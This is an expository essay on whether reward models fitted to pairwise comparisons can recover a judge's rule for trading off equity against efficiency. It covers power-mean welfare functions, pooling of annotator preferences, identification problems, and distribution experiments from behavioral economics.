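# Can Reward Models Learned from Comparisons Recover How People Trade Off Equity Against Efficiency?

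## The question and the tools it needs

A policy maker must choose between two outcomes for two other people. One outcome gives the first person 3 and the second nothing, and the other gives each person 1. The first outcome, (3, 0), has the higher total, 3 against 2, but (1, 1) is better for whoever is worst off, who gets 1 instead of 0. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, where they ask whether an observer could infer from a policy maker's past decisions which standard that person had in mind.

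The first standard is the sum rule, which philosophers call utilitarian when the payoffs measure well-being. The second is maximin. Someone who chooses (1, 1) gives up one unit of the total to close the gap between the two people. Economists call the willingness to do this inequality aversion. The person who compares the outcomes is the judge (in machine learning, an annotator or labeler), and the people who gain or lose are the recipients. A distribution rule is the formula a judge uses, knowingly or not, to combine the recipients' payoffs into one ranking of outcomes.

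Researchers already collect such judgments for practical purposes. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) list projects that use two-way choices to learn how people would distribute kidneys, food donations and medical resources. Language model developers train on the same kind of data, at a much larger scale and with many judges at once. This raises the questions of whether an observer can recover one judge's distribution rule from that judge's choices, and what happens to that rule when a single model is trained on the choices of many judges.

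### Recovering a rule from choices

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, describe the task through an experimenter, Alice, who gives a subject, Bob, a long series of two-way choices. Alice succeeds if, given enough answers, she can approximate Bob's ranking of all the alternatives as closely as she likes, including pairs she never showed him. In one version Bob always follows his ranking, and in the other he makes mistakes and Alice assumes only that he is more likely than not to pick the alternative he prefers. In both versions she has to restrict the possible rankings in advance, because some, such as indifference between all alternatives, are consistent with any answers.

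For distribution rules, a convenient restriction is a family of formulas with one adjustable number. The power mean is such a family. Take n recipients with positive payoffs u₁, …, uₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. The power mean with exponent p is

M(u; p) = (w₁u₁^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)  for p ≠ 0,

M(u; 0) = u₁^w₁ × … × uₙ^wₙ.

With equal weights, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group the same way the sum rule does. At p = 0, the formula ranks outcomes by the product of the payoffs, which economists call Nash welfare. As p tends to minus infinity, the value tends to the smallest payoff, which is the maximin rule. Economists call this family CES (constant elasticity of substitution) and write ρ instead of p.

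The outcome (4, 1) shows how the exponent works:

| Exponent p | Calculation | Value of (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4 + 1) / 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | √(4 × 1) | 2 |
| −1 | 2 / (1/4 + 1/1) | 1.6 |
| toward −∞ | smaller of 4 and 1 | 1 |

An equal outcome (c, c) has the value c for any exponent, so the number in the last column is the equal payoff that the judge considers as good as (4, 1). A judge with p = −1 would accept a total of 3.2 in equal shares in place of a total of 5 split into 4 and 1. The values approach the minimum as p falls because a negative exponent turns large payoffs into small numbers. At p = −10, the payoff of 1 contributes 1 to the sum and the payoff of 4 contributes about one millionth.

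Pardeshi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that only this family meets a short list of conditions. Among them are that a gain to a recipient should never make an outcome worse, that the recipients' names should not matter, and that multiplying every payoff by the same factor should not change the ranking. The conditions are reasonable, but they lead to a drawback when a payoff is zero, as in (3, 0) from the opening example. The formula needs positive payoffs, though it can still be calculated with a zero for exponents between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the product is zero, and for negative p the value tends to zero as the smaller payoff does. A judge with p at or below zero would therefore treat any outcome that leaves one recipient with nothing as worthless, however much the other gets. Rival families, such as those that subtract a penalty for the gaps between payoffs, do not have this feature.

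Within the family, recovering a judge's rule means finding p. The value of (3, 0) is 3 × 2^(−1/p) for positive p, which equals 1 when p is about 0.63. A judge who chooses (1, 1) over (3, 0) therefore has an exponent below 0.63. This choice doesn't narrow the exponent further, because maximin, the product rule and a mild inequality aversion at p = 0.5 all favor (1, 1). A second choice, between (4, 1) and (1.8, 1.8), separates some of the remaining candidates. According to the table, a judge with p = 0 prefers (4, 1), while a judge with p = −1 prefers the equal split. Each additional well-placed choice narrows the range of possible exponents further.

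All of this assumes that the judge has one rule and applies it to each choice separately. Flanigan and Si doubt both assumptions. Suppose a judge choosing between (3, 0) and (1, 1) expects a second choice between (0, 3) and (1, 1). Taking the unequal option both times gives each recipient 3, while taking the equal split both times gives each 2. Even a thoroughly egalitarian judge could therefore choose (3, 0) and appear to follow the sum rule. Flanigan and Si prove that some concerns about a whole policy, rather than any single case, cannot be detected from case-by-case comparisons, even by an analyst who suspects them. They also point out that a judge may hold two priorities and be unable to settle between them. If forced to choose, such a judge may answer arbitrarily, and the analyst will record the answer as a preference or as noise. Using one-off payoffs, with no decisions before or after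 them, reduces the first problem, but the second remains wherever the choice is forced.

### From comparisons to a reward model

People who judge AI outputs usually compare passages of text, not payoffs listed as numbers. For example, a prompt might ask how a charity should split a grant between two villages. One output proposes sending all the money where it does the most good, another proposes giving each village half, and the judge picks one. A reward model learns from choices like this, mixed in with a great many about tone, accuracy and format. It gives each output a single number, its score.

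The scores are used in a larger procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Current systems also go through other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is used for qualities that have no answer key, and the fairness of a division is surely one of them.

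The link between a score and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each option i has a positive strength sᵢ and that a judge picks i over j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score, sᵢ = e^(rᵢ), turns this into

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)),

the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores mean a probability of one half. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

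To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number. For every comparison in the data they compute the probability that the current scores assign to the judge's actual choice, and they take the negative logarithm of it as the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen output leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices. For example, take a single pair of outputs whose scores can take any value. If judges pick the first output 75 times out of 100, the best-fitting lead is log(75/25), about 1.1, and the fitted probability is exactly 75%. If they pick it all 100 times, no finite lead is best, because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

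So the size of a lead reflects how consistently people choose, not necessarily how much better they think the winner is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment (2026)* also questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering when comparisons are the only evidence. This objection is less damaging for distribution rules, because the exponent p is a property of the ordering of outcomes.

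Only differences in scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. In practice, judges compare outputs to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant to each prompt's scores changes nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which an operator can keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. Comparisons of the two actions fix the difference in reward at each mileage, but shifting both low-mileage rewards by −0.76 and both high-mileage rewards by 0.10 leaves every choice probability unchanged. Similarly, comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a score of 2 for one charity's division is better or worse than a score of 1 for another's.

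The last step of RLHF uses the reward model's scores to change how often the system produces each output. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution of outputs. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If β = 10 and one output scores 0.3 higher than another, this multiplies the ratio of the first output's probability to the second's by about 20. A reward model that slightly favors equal or efficient divisions can therefore produce a system that strongly favors them.

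### Two aggregations

A distribution rule is how one judge combines the outcomes of different recipients. A reward model trained on many people's choices also needs a pooling rule, which combines the preferences of different judges. The two are easy to confuse because either can use sums, products or minimums.

Let judge A follow the sum rule and judge B follow maximin, and give both of them the opening choice:

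| Judge | Distribution rule | Value of (3, 0) | Value of (1, 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sum rule | 3 | 2 | (3, 0) |
| B | Maximin | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Neither judge has made a mistake, and the table doesn't determine what a single score should be. A vote gives a tie, and so does adding the values in each column, 3 against 3. But we can't tell from A's choices which scale is right for A's values. A would rank the options the same way using averages, with values 1.5 and 1, and then the column totals would be 1.5 and 2, so (1, 1) would win.

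A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from A and B gives (3, 0) and (1, 1) equal scores, because each outcome wins half the time. This pooling is correct if the developer wanted A and B to count equally. Reading the scores as one judge's opinion would be a mistake, though, because only a power-mean judge with p = 0.63 would be indifferent between the two outcomes, and no such judge made these comparisons.

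The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Suppose the developer keeps track of who answered what, fits A and B separately and recovers both distribution rules perfectly. The developer then weights the rules by the number of comparisons each person supplied, 900 from A and 100 from B. The combined win rate of (3, 0) is 90%, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.2. B has a ninth of A's influence because B supplied fewer comparisons.

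Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual pipeline treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, so it pools their preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. In an idealized case, the resulting ranking is that of the Borda count, an old voting rule. Some systems model each person's preferences before pooling them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems (2026)* describes one, the WeBuildAI framework, which has a separate component for each stakeholder. Each component ranks the alternatives, and the framework then merges the rankings by an explicit Borda rule. An observer can therefore inspect one stakeholder's priorities without the others' mixed in.

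The word "inequality" also means different things at the two levels. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every annotator with a response worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The totals match, but the first has the higher product. The arithmetic is that of the power mean, but here the inequality is in how satisfied the judges are with the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, likewise study objectives that penalize the spread of utility across voters. If a developer adopted such an objective for a population in which every judge follows the sum rule, the trained system would still favor (3, 0).

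### Identification, data and prediction

Whether a rule can be recovered depends first on whether it is identified. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity in econometrics as identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with a model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely. This question comes before the choice of estimation method, because no method can converge on a quantity that the data and assumptions leave undetermined.

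If an error-free judge ranks allocations by a power mean, comparisons can identify its exponent p. When the judge compares (4, 1) with (c, c) for every c between 1 and 4, the judge switches to the equal split once c exceeds the power mean of (4, 1). Each exponent gives (4, 1) a different power mean, so the switching point determines p. But if every comparison is between two equal splits, such as (2, 2) and (3, 3), all exponents give the same answers, and no number of comparisons can identify p.

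Pooling judges' answers can also make their preferences impossible to identify. Suppose each judge anonymously answers one question, and half choose each option. Halpern and colleagues note that such data cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Adding more anonymous judges who each answer once would not help. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that when voters' utilities are linear in the features of the options, the variance of those utilities cannot be identified from one comparison per voter.

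Similar gaps are well known in reward learning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, trace part of the problem to assumptions about how people choose between short stretches of an agent's behavior. The common assumption is that people tend to prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. If they do, even exhaustive comparisons can fail to identify a reward function that leads to the same optimal behavior as the true one, for example when the judge never errs. If people instead choose by how far each stretch departs from the best available decisions, exhaustive comparisons are enough.

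Having too little data is a different problem. If a judge prefers (4, 1) to (1.6, 1.6) but prefers (1.7, 1.7) to (4, 1), the exponent lies between −1 and about −0.7, and comparing (4, 1) with equal splits between those two would narrow the range. More data will not necessarily narrow the possibilities in this way when the analyst allows every kind of ranking. *Preference Identification (2018)*, an early version of the work by Chambers and colleagues, argues that large finite data sets do not in general give close approximations, even where infinite data would settle everything. The later version supplies conditions that prevent this. The main condition, which universal indifference violates, is that whenever one alternative is at least as good as another, there are two alternatives near them for which the preference is strict.

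Predicting choices well is a weaker result than either. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, when the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed to learn a power mean grows only logarithmically with the number of recipients. Their guarantee bounds the share of choices that the fitted rule gets wrong, but it does not bound the error in p. They hope to both imitate and understand a decision maker, and the guarantee applies most directly to imitation.

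Maximin and the rule with p = −10 value two-person outcomes similarly, but they can differ greatly when there are many recipients. The value of (4, 1) is 1.07 at p = −10 and 1 under maximin. If the alternative is an equal split, the two rules disagree only when it gives each person between 1 and 1.07. A data set of two-person choices might therefore never distinguish the rules, and either would predict it almost perfectly. But suppose there are a thousand recipients, of whom one has 1 and the rest have 4. Maximin still values the outcome at 1, while the rule with p = −10 values it at 2.0. A maximin judge would accept 1.5 for everyone instead, cutting the total from 3,997 to 1,500, and a judge with p = −10 would refuse.

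## Choosing candidate rules and the comparisons that separate them

An analyst who fits a power mean to a judge's choices will always get an exponent, even if the judge was following a different kind of rule. So the analyst has to first decide which families of rules to consider, then find questions that judges using rules from different families would answer differently.

### The candidate families

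Economists devised most of the alternatives to explain laboratory games in which the person deciding also collects a payoff. The best known comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike gaps between their own payoff and other people's. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, write the utility of judge i in a group of n people as

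Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other people. The first penalty is for those who have more than the judge, and the second is for those who have less. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000. In it, the judge cares only about his or her own payoff and share of the total. For any given payoff, the judge is happiest with a share of exactly 1/n and doesn't care how the rest is split among the others.

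Both models are self-centered, in that they compare other people with the judge and never with each other. Neither survives the move to a judge with no stake. In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, a judge who receives nothing has a share of zero in every outcome and is indifferent between all of them. If we set the judge's payoff to zero in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, only the envy term remains, and the judge ranks outcomes by how little the recipients get. The natural replacement penalizes the gaps between all pairs of recipients:

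W = total − b/(n − 1) × (sum of the gaps between all pairs).

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, start from the disinterested case instead. Their criterion is

W = δ × minimum + (1 − δ) × total,

with δ between 0 and 1. The sum rule is δ = 0 and maximin is δ = 1. A judge with a stake maximizes a weighted average of W and the judge's own payoff, and a judge without one simply maximizes W.

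Rank-weighted rules sort the payoffs from lowest to highest and give each position its own weight, with the largest weight at the bottom:

W = a₁ × lowest + a₂ × second lowest + … + aₙ × highest,  a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ.

They are often called Gini-type rules, after the inequality index computed from pairwise gaps. Charness and Rabin's own formula gives extra weight only to the lowest payoff. They remark in a footnote that weights declining gradually from the lowest payoff to the highest would be more realistic but more complicated.

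The last candidate is the power mean, which with equal weights applies unchanged to a judge who has no stake. Experimenters who apply it to judges with a stake usually give the judge's own payoff a separate weight. In *Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences*, Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022) show that this weight stops mattering as the rule approaches maximin, because the rule's value becomes the smaller payoff. That version therefore cannot represent someone who always takes three times as much as the other person, whatever the price of giving. Inukai and colleagues argue that this defect is partly why the exponent appears to measure a trade-off between equality and efficiency, and they correct it by using a second formula for negative p (their ρ is −p). With equal weights the two formulas rank outcomes identically, so the defect does not affect a judge with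 no stake.

### Why two recipients are not enough

With two recipients, several of these families turn out to be the same. Let the larger payoff be x and the smaller y. The total is x + y and the gap is x − y, which equals the total minus twice the minimum. Therefore

total − b × gap = total − b × (total − 2 × minimum) = (1 − b) × total + 2b × minimum.

The left side describes a judge who dislikes gaps, and the right side describes a judge who cares about the total and about whoever is worst off. For b between 0 and 1, the two judges answer every two-recipient comparison the same way, so an analyst cannot determine from such comparisons which description is right. Dividing by 1 + b turns the right side into Charness and Rabin's criterion with δ = 2b/(1 + b), so b = 1/3 corresponds to δ = 1/2. Both sides are also rank-weighted rules, with weight 1 + b on the smaller payoff and 1 − b on the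 larger.

The equivalence ends at b = 1. Above that, the larger payoff has a negative weight, so the judge would take money from the richer person and destroy it. That is never an improvement under a mix of total and minimum.

The power mean remains distinct even with two recipients. A judge with b = 1/3 and a judge who follows the product rule are both indifferent between (4, 1) and (2, 2). Taking 1 from everyone gives (3, 0) and (1, 1), the choice that opened the previous section. The first judge is still indifferent, because the gaps haven't changed and both totals have fallen by 2. The second now prefers (1, 1), because the product of (3, 0) is zero. Adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone therefore separates power means from rules that are linear in the payoffs.

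To separate the linear rules from one another, we need a third recipient. The weights they give to each position are then:

| Rule | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mix of total and minimum | 1 | 1 − δ | 1 − δ |
| Total minus pairwise gaps | 1 + b | 1 | 1 − b |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A mix of the total and the minimum gives the middle and highest values equal weight, while the gap rule gives the middle value more. The outcomes (1, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 6) both have a total of 9 and a minimum of 1, so a judge who follows any such mix is indifferent between them. The pairwise gaps add up to 6 in the first outcome and 10 in the second, so a judge who follows the gap rule picks (1, 4, 4).

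One such choice proves little, because an indifferent judge may pick (1, 4, 4) by chance. Raising the 6 to 6.3 breaks the tie, so every judge whose mix gives the total any weight should choose (1, 2, 6.3). A judge who follows the gap rule still chooses (1, 4, 4) if b is above about 0.13. Consistently choosing (1, 4, 4) would rule out the mix but would not establish the gap rule. The product rule also favors (1, 4, 4), with 16 against 12 in the original pair, and every power mean with a finite exponent below 1 ranks that pair the same way.

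### Charness and Rabin's games

Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, and paid them for one or two of their choices. In the games that matter most here, one person chose between two ways to divide money, so there was no earlier move to reward or punish.

A two-person game can test the Fehr-Schmidt model when the judge is one of the two people, because the model gives a negative weight to the payoff of someone who is ahead of the judge. In one game, the judge received 400 either way and chose whether the other person got 400 or 750, and 69% of 26 judges chose 750. In another game, giving the other person 750 instead of 400 cost the judge 25 and put the judge behind. About half of the 80 judges in two sessions chose to give the 750.

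Over the seven games of this kind, 97% of the 232 choices were consistent with wanting both people to have more, with extra concern for whoever had less, and 75% were consistent with aversion to gaps. Both figures overstate the support for the theories, since many choices fit almost any theory. When a theory allowed only one answer, people chose that answer 87% of the time for the first theory and 46% for the second. But when Charness and Rabin fitted one set of weights to all the two-person games, including those with an earlier move, the other person's payoff had a weight of about 0.42 when the judge was ahead and about zero when the judge was behind. The near-zero weight is evidence against envy, but it is little evidence of generosity toward people who are better off.

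Two of the three-person games come close to having a judge with no stake. The judge's own payoff was the same either way, and the experimenters kept its size secret so that the judge would not compare it with the others'. One of these games is the (3, 0) against (1, 1) choice multiplied by 400:

| Choice for two other people | Judges | Chose equal split | Equal split implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (1200, 0) | 22 | 82% | δ > 0.50, or b > 0.33, or p < 0.63 |
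| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 24 | 46% | δ > 0.93, or b > 0.87, or p < −10.7 |

Charness and Rabin conclude that people care about both the total and the minimum. The data fit that conclusion, but because only two recipients' payoffs vary, the equivalence above means the data fit a dislike of gaps equally well. The last column, calculated from the formulas, also shows that how extreme a preference looks depends on the family used to describe it. Nearly half of the judges refused to take 25 from one person to give another 350, a choice that implies an extreme-sounding exponent below −10.

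A third game tests the Bolton-Ockenfels model. The judge chose between an equal division, which gave the judge and two others 575 each, and a division that gave the judge 600 and the others 900 and 300. The judge's share is one third in both, and the second option pays the judge more, so the model implies that every judge would take it. However, 54% of the 24 judges took the equal division.

### Engelmann and Strobel's three-person choices

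Engelmann and Strobel built a whole experiment around groups of three. They recruited 586 economics and business students in Berlin, and each student chose once among three divisions. The judge was always person 2, whose payoff was usually the same in all three, so self-interest gave no reason to prefer any of them. In most versions the students chose before learning which role they would have. Five of the versions, with 30 students each, show the logic. Payoffs are in German marks, with the judge's in the middle:

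| Version | A | B | C | Chose A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fx | (17, 10, 9) | (18, 10, 5) | (19, 10, 1) | 87% / 7% / 7% |
| Ex | (21, 12, 3) | (17, 12, 4) | (13, 12, 5) | 40% / 17% / 43% |
| N | (16, 8, 5) | (13, 8, 3) | (10, 8, 1) | 70% / 27% / 3% |
| R | (11, 12, 2) | (8, 12, 3) | (5, 12, 4) | 27% / 20% / 53% |
| P | (14, 4, 5) | (11, 4, 6) | (8, 4, 7) | 60% / 7% / 33% |

Option A always has the highest total. In Fx it also has the highest minimum and the smallest Fehr-Schmidt penalty, and nearly everyone chose it. In Ex, C has the highest minimum and the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts C, but the students split almost evenly. In N, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts C, which leaves both other people poorer than A does, and one student in thirty chose it. The model also fails in R, where both self-centered models predict A but most students chose C, which has the highest minimum.

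Engelmann and Strobel then pooled the data and estimated how each quantity affected the odds of a student choosing an option. An extra mark in the total multiplied the odds by 1.23, and an extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied them by 1.49. The two Fehr-Schmidt penalties had no significant effect. When the researchers left out the worst-off person's payoff, the penalty became highly significant, which suggests that the Fehr-Schmidt model's earlier successes came from its overlap with maximin.

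Version P is the most useful for telling the disinterested rules apart. The minimum is 4 in every option, so any mix of the minimum and the total that puts some weight on the total implies A. The third of students who chose C were not following such a mix. To choose C under a rank-weighted rule, they would have to value a mark for the middle person more than three times as much as a mark for the top person, which in the gap rule means b above 2/3. A judge who chose A could therefore still have a milder dislike of gaps while also caring about the total. A judge who follows a power mean would choose A for exponents above about −0.3, B for exponents between about −0.3 and −2, and C for exponents below −2. Only two students chose B. The judge was also the poorest of the three in P, so some students who chose C may just have wanted the others to have less.

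### The replies

In the most damaging reply, the objection was to who had taken part. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, repeated two of the versions, including P, with students of economics and business and with other people, all of whom knew their roles in advance. These are the results for P:

| Group | Number | Chose A | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
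| Economics and business students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

Across all the data, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than other participants to choose the most equal division, after adjusting for gender. Women were about 10 points more likely to choose it than men. Political views, which the researchers measured for only part of the sample, made almost no difference.

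Fehr and colleagues also criticized the statistics. In these games, the total payoff, the judge's own payoff and the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties are linearly dependent, so a regression has to leave one out. Engelmann and Strobel left out the judge's payoff and found no effect of the penalties. If the regression leaves out the penalty for being ahead instead, the total payoff becomes statistically insignificant.

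The *American Economic Review* published a version of this comment in 2006, along with one by Bolton and Ockenfels and a reply by Engelmann and Strobel. In a later survey, *Preferences over Income Distributions* (2007), Engelmann and Strobel answer that the Berkeley students in Charness and Rabin's study were not economists and still cared strongly about the total payoff and the lowest payoff. Bolton and Ockenfels's comment used votes on how to divide money and concluded that people would pay more for equality than for efficiency. Engelmann and Strobel object that those votes offered much smaller gains in efficiency than in equality, and that voters could always choose a perfectly equal division, which seems to have a special appeal.

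The new results for P are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people follow a mix of total and minimum. The minimum doesn't vary in P, so concern for the worst-off person cannot explain why more than half of the non-economists gave up 4 of 23 marks to even out the other two payoffs. The Berkeley evidence doesn't resolve this, because most of the games there had only two people, and in the one three-person game without an earlier move, choosing 575 for everyone fits a dislike of gaps as well as it fits concern for the minimum. Engelmann and Strobel's survey partly supports the critics. It describes games with four and five people in which fewer participants followed the mix when doing so was costly for the second-poorest person, and it suggests weights that decline with rank. An analyst who expects judges to disagree should include rules with such weights from the start.

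### Equality or curved utility

If the payoffs are sums of money, even perfect answers about many recipients leave it unclear whether a judge gives up money for the sake of equality or follows the sum rule and thinks that money is worth more to people who have less of it. One judge might rank outcomes by the power mean with p = 1/2, which for two recipients is ((√x + √y)/2)² and increases with √x + √y. A second judge might think that a person's well-being is the square root of that person's money and add up well-being, which also ranks outcomes by √x + √y. The two judges therefore agree on every comparison. For example, both consider (4, 1) exactly as good as 2.25 for each person.

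The same is true for every exponent below 1. For example, the product rule on money is the sum rule with logarithmic utility. More generally, if well-being is money raised to a positive power a, and the judge applies a power mean with exponent q to well-being, then the exponent on money is p = a × q. Choices over money can therefore identify p, but not a and q separately.

Information about a would break the tie. If p is 0.5 and a separate study finds that a is also 0.5, then q is 1 and the judge follows the sum rule. If the study finds that a is 0.8, then q is about 0.63 and the judge still gives some weight to equal well-being. The recipients' own choices between gambles could provide an estimate of a, if attitudes to risk reflect the kind of well-being the judge has in mind. But these choices don't fix the zero point of a utility scale, which affects the estimate of q unless q is 1. The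 sum rule can still be tested, because adding a constant to everyone's utility leaves the ranking of totals unchanged. Pardeshi and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the recipients' utilities as known, and for food donations they use estimates from earlier work.

People who prefer the equality reading can point to the small stakes in experiments. Suppose each recipient already has 50,000 and utility is the square root of total wealth. The smallest equal split that a judge who adds up utilities would accept in place of (4, 1) is then almost exactly 2.5 each. Someone who accepts 2.25 must care about something besides the value of money to the recipients. Defenders of the sum rule can reply that judges ignore the recipients' bank balances and treat the 4 and the 1 as all that each person has. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj propose a model in which utility is curved in each person's experimental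 payoff, and Engelmann and Strobel find that this model can account for many choices that a linear mix cannot.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) estimates curvature and aversion to gaps together. Participants chose between random pairs of divisions, with payoffs from 1 to 5 for themselves and one other person, and the study compared 526 candidate utility functions. In the selected function, sensitivity to the other person's payoff grew more than proportionally with the size of that payoff. Diminishing value would produce the reverse, so this counts against the idea that apparent concern for equality is only curved utility. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the curve describes how participants value the other person's payoff, not how much good the money does.

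The ambiguity is complete for power means, but rules that depend on rank can escape it. In a sum of utilities, a person who gets the same amount in both options cancels out. So ask a judge to choose between (2, 10) and (5, 5) for two people while a third person gets 1 either way, and then ask again with the third person getting 20:

| Rule | Third person gets 1 | Third person gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
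| Sum of square roots (p = 1/2) | (2, 10) | (2, 10) |
| Product rule (p = 0) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Total minus gaps, b = 1/2 | (5, 5) | (2, 10) |
| Total and minimum, δ = 1/2 | (2, 10) | (5, 5) |

The judge who follows the mix switches to (5, 5) when the third person is rich, because the person with 2 is then the worst off. The judge who follows the gap rule switches away from (5, 5). When the third person is poor, the 10 is the highest payoff and counts half as much as the payoff below it. When the third person is rich, the 10 moves to the middle and its weight doubles. A judge who reliably switches in either direction is not adding up utilities that depend only on each person's own money. The sum rule could still fit these choices if the recipients themselves care about who has more, so that each person's well-being depends on everyone's payoff. The judge's choices would look the same in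 that case, so testing it would take evidence about the recipients.

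## Designing choices with budget sets

Finding a judge's exponent from two-way choices takes many well-chosen questions. Economists have a faster format, in which they give the judge a sum of money, set a price for passing it to someone else, and let the judge pick any division they can afford. The budget set is the set of all affordable divisions.

The format grew out of the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to split a sum with a stranger. In the usual version, giving a dollar costs a dollar, so the total is the same however the person splits it, and the choice involves no tradeoff between equality and efficiency.

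### Changing the price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving. They recruited 176 students from economics courses and gave each of them eight or eleven decisions on paper. In one decision, a student divided 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept and 1 point if passed to an anonymous partner. Giving the partner 1 point therefore cost the student 3 points, so the price of giving was 3. In another decision, a kept token was worth 1 point and a passed token 3, so the price was 1/3. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly drawn decision per student.

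On average, the students passed 32% of their tokens at a price of 1/3 and 20% at a price of 3, but hardly any individual student followed this pattern. Forty students kept everything at every price. Another 25 always equalized the two payoffs, as maximin requires, by passing 10 of the 40 tokens at a price of 1/3 and 30 at a price of 3. Eleven followed the sum rule and gave each token to whoever would get more points from it.

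The other 100 students fell between the pure types. Andreoni and Miller grouped them by the type they most resembled and fitted one exponent to each group, rather than estimating a rule for each student, because each had made so few decisions. The exponents were 0.62 for the group closest to selfishness, −0.35 for the group closest to maximin and 0.67 for the group closest to the sum rule.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in the working paper *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected enough choices from each person to study participants individually. Their 76 participants at Berkeley each made 50 decisions. For each one, a computer program showed a random budget line on a graph, with the participant's own payoff on one axis and the other person's on the other. The participant moved a pointer to the preferred division and clicked. The lines varied in slope and in distance from the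 origin, so they crossed often, and the display did not highlight any division. At the end, the program picked one of each participant's decisions and paid it out.

Paying for only one randomly chosen round is meant to remove the motive to balance one choice against another, which is the motive Flanigan and Si warned about. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) used the same interface in a later study, *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, and acknowledge that this works only under strict assumptions. They add that participants could hardly plan how to balance their choices without knowing which budget lines were coming.

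### From a chosen division to an exponent

Let x be the judge's own payoff, y the other person's payoff, k the price of giving and m the budget. The judge can afford any division with x + ky = m. Suppose for now that the judge counts both people equally and follows a power mean with an exponent p below 1. A small increase in a payoff raises the power mean in proportion to that payoff to the power p − 1. Giving up one unit of x buys 1/k units of y, so at the best division the two effects balance:

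x^(p−1) = y^(p−1) / k,  and therefore  y/x = k^(−1/(1−p)).

Multiplying by k gives the ratio of spending on the other person to spending on oneself, k^(−p/(1−p)). The share of the budget that the judge spends on the other person is then

s = 1 / (1 + k^(p/(1−p))).

| Rule | Price 1/4 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| p = −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| p = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
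| p = 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Sum rule | all | any share | nothing |

When the price of giving is 1, every judge with an exponent below 1 spends half the budget on the other person, so these judges all make the same choice in the ordinary dictator game. Their choices differ at other prices. With a budget of 60 and a price of 4, a judge with exponent p = −1 keeps 20 and spends 40 to give the other person 10, while a judge with p = 1/2 keeps 48 and spends 12 to give the other person 3.

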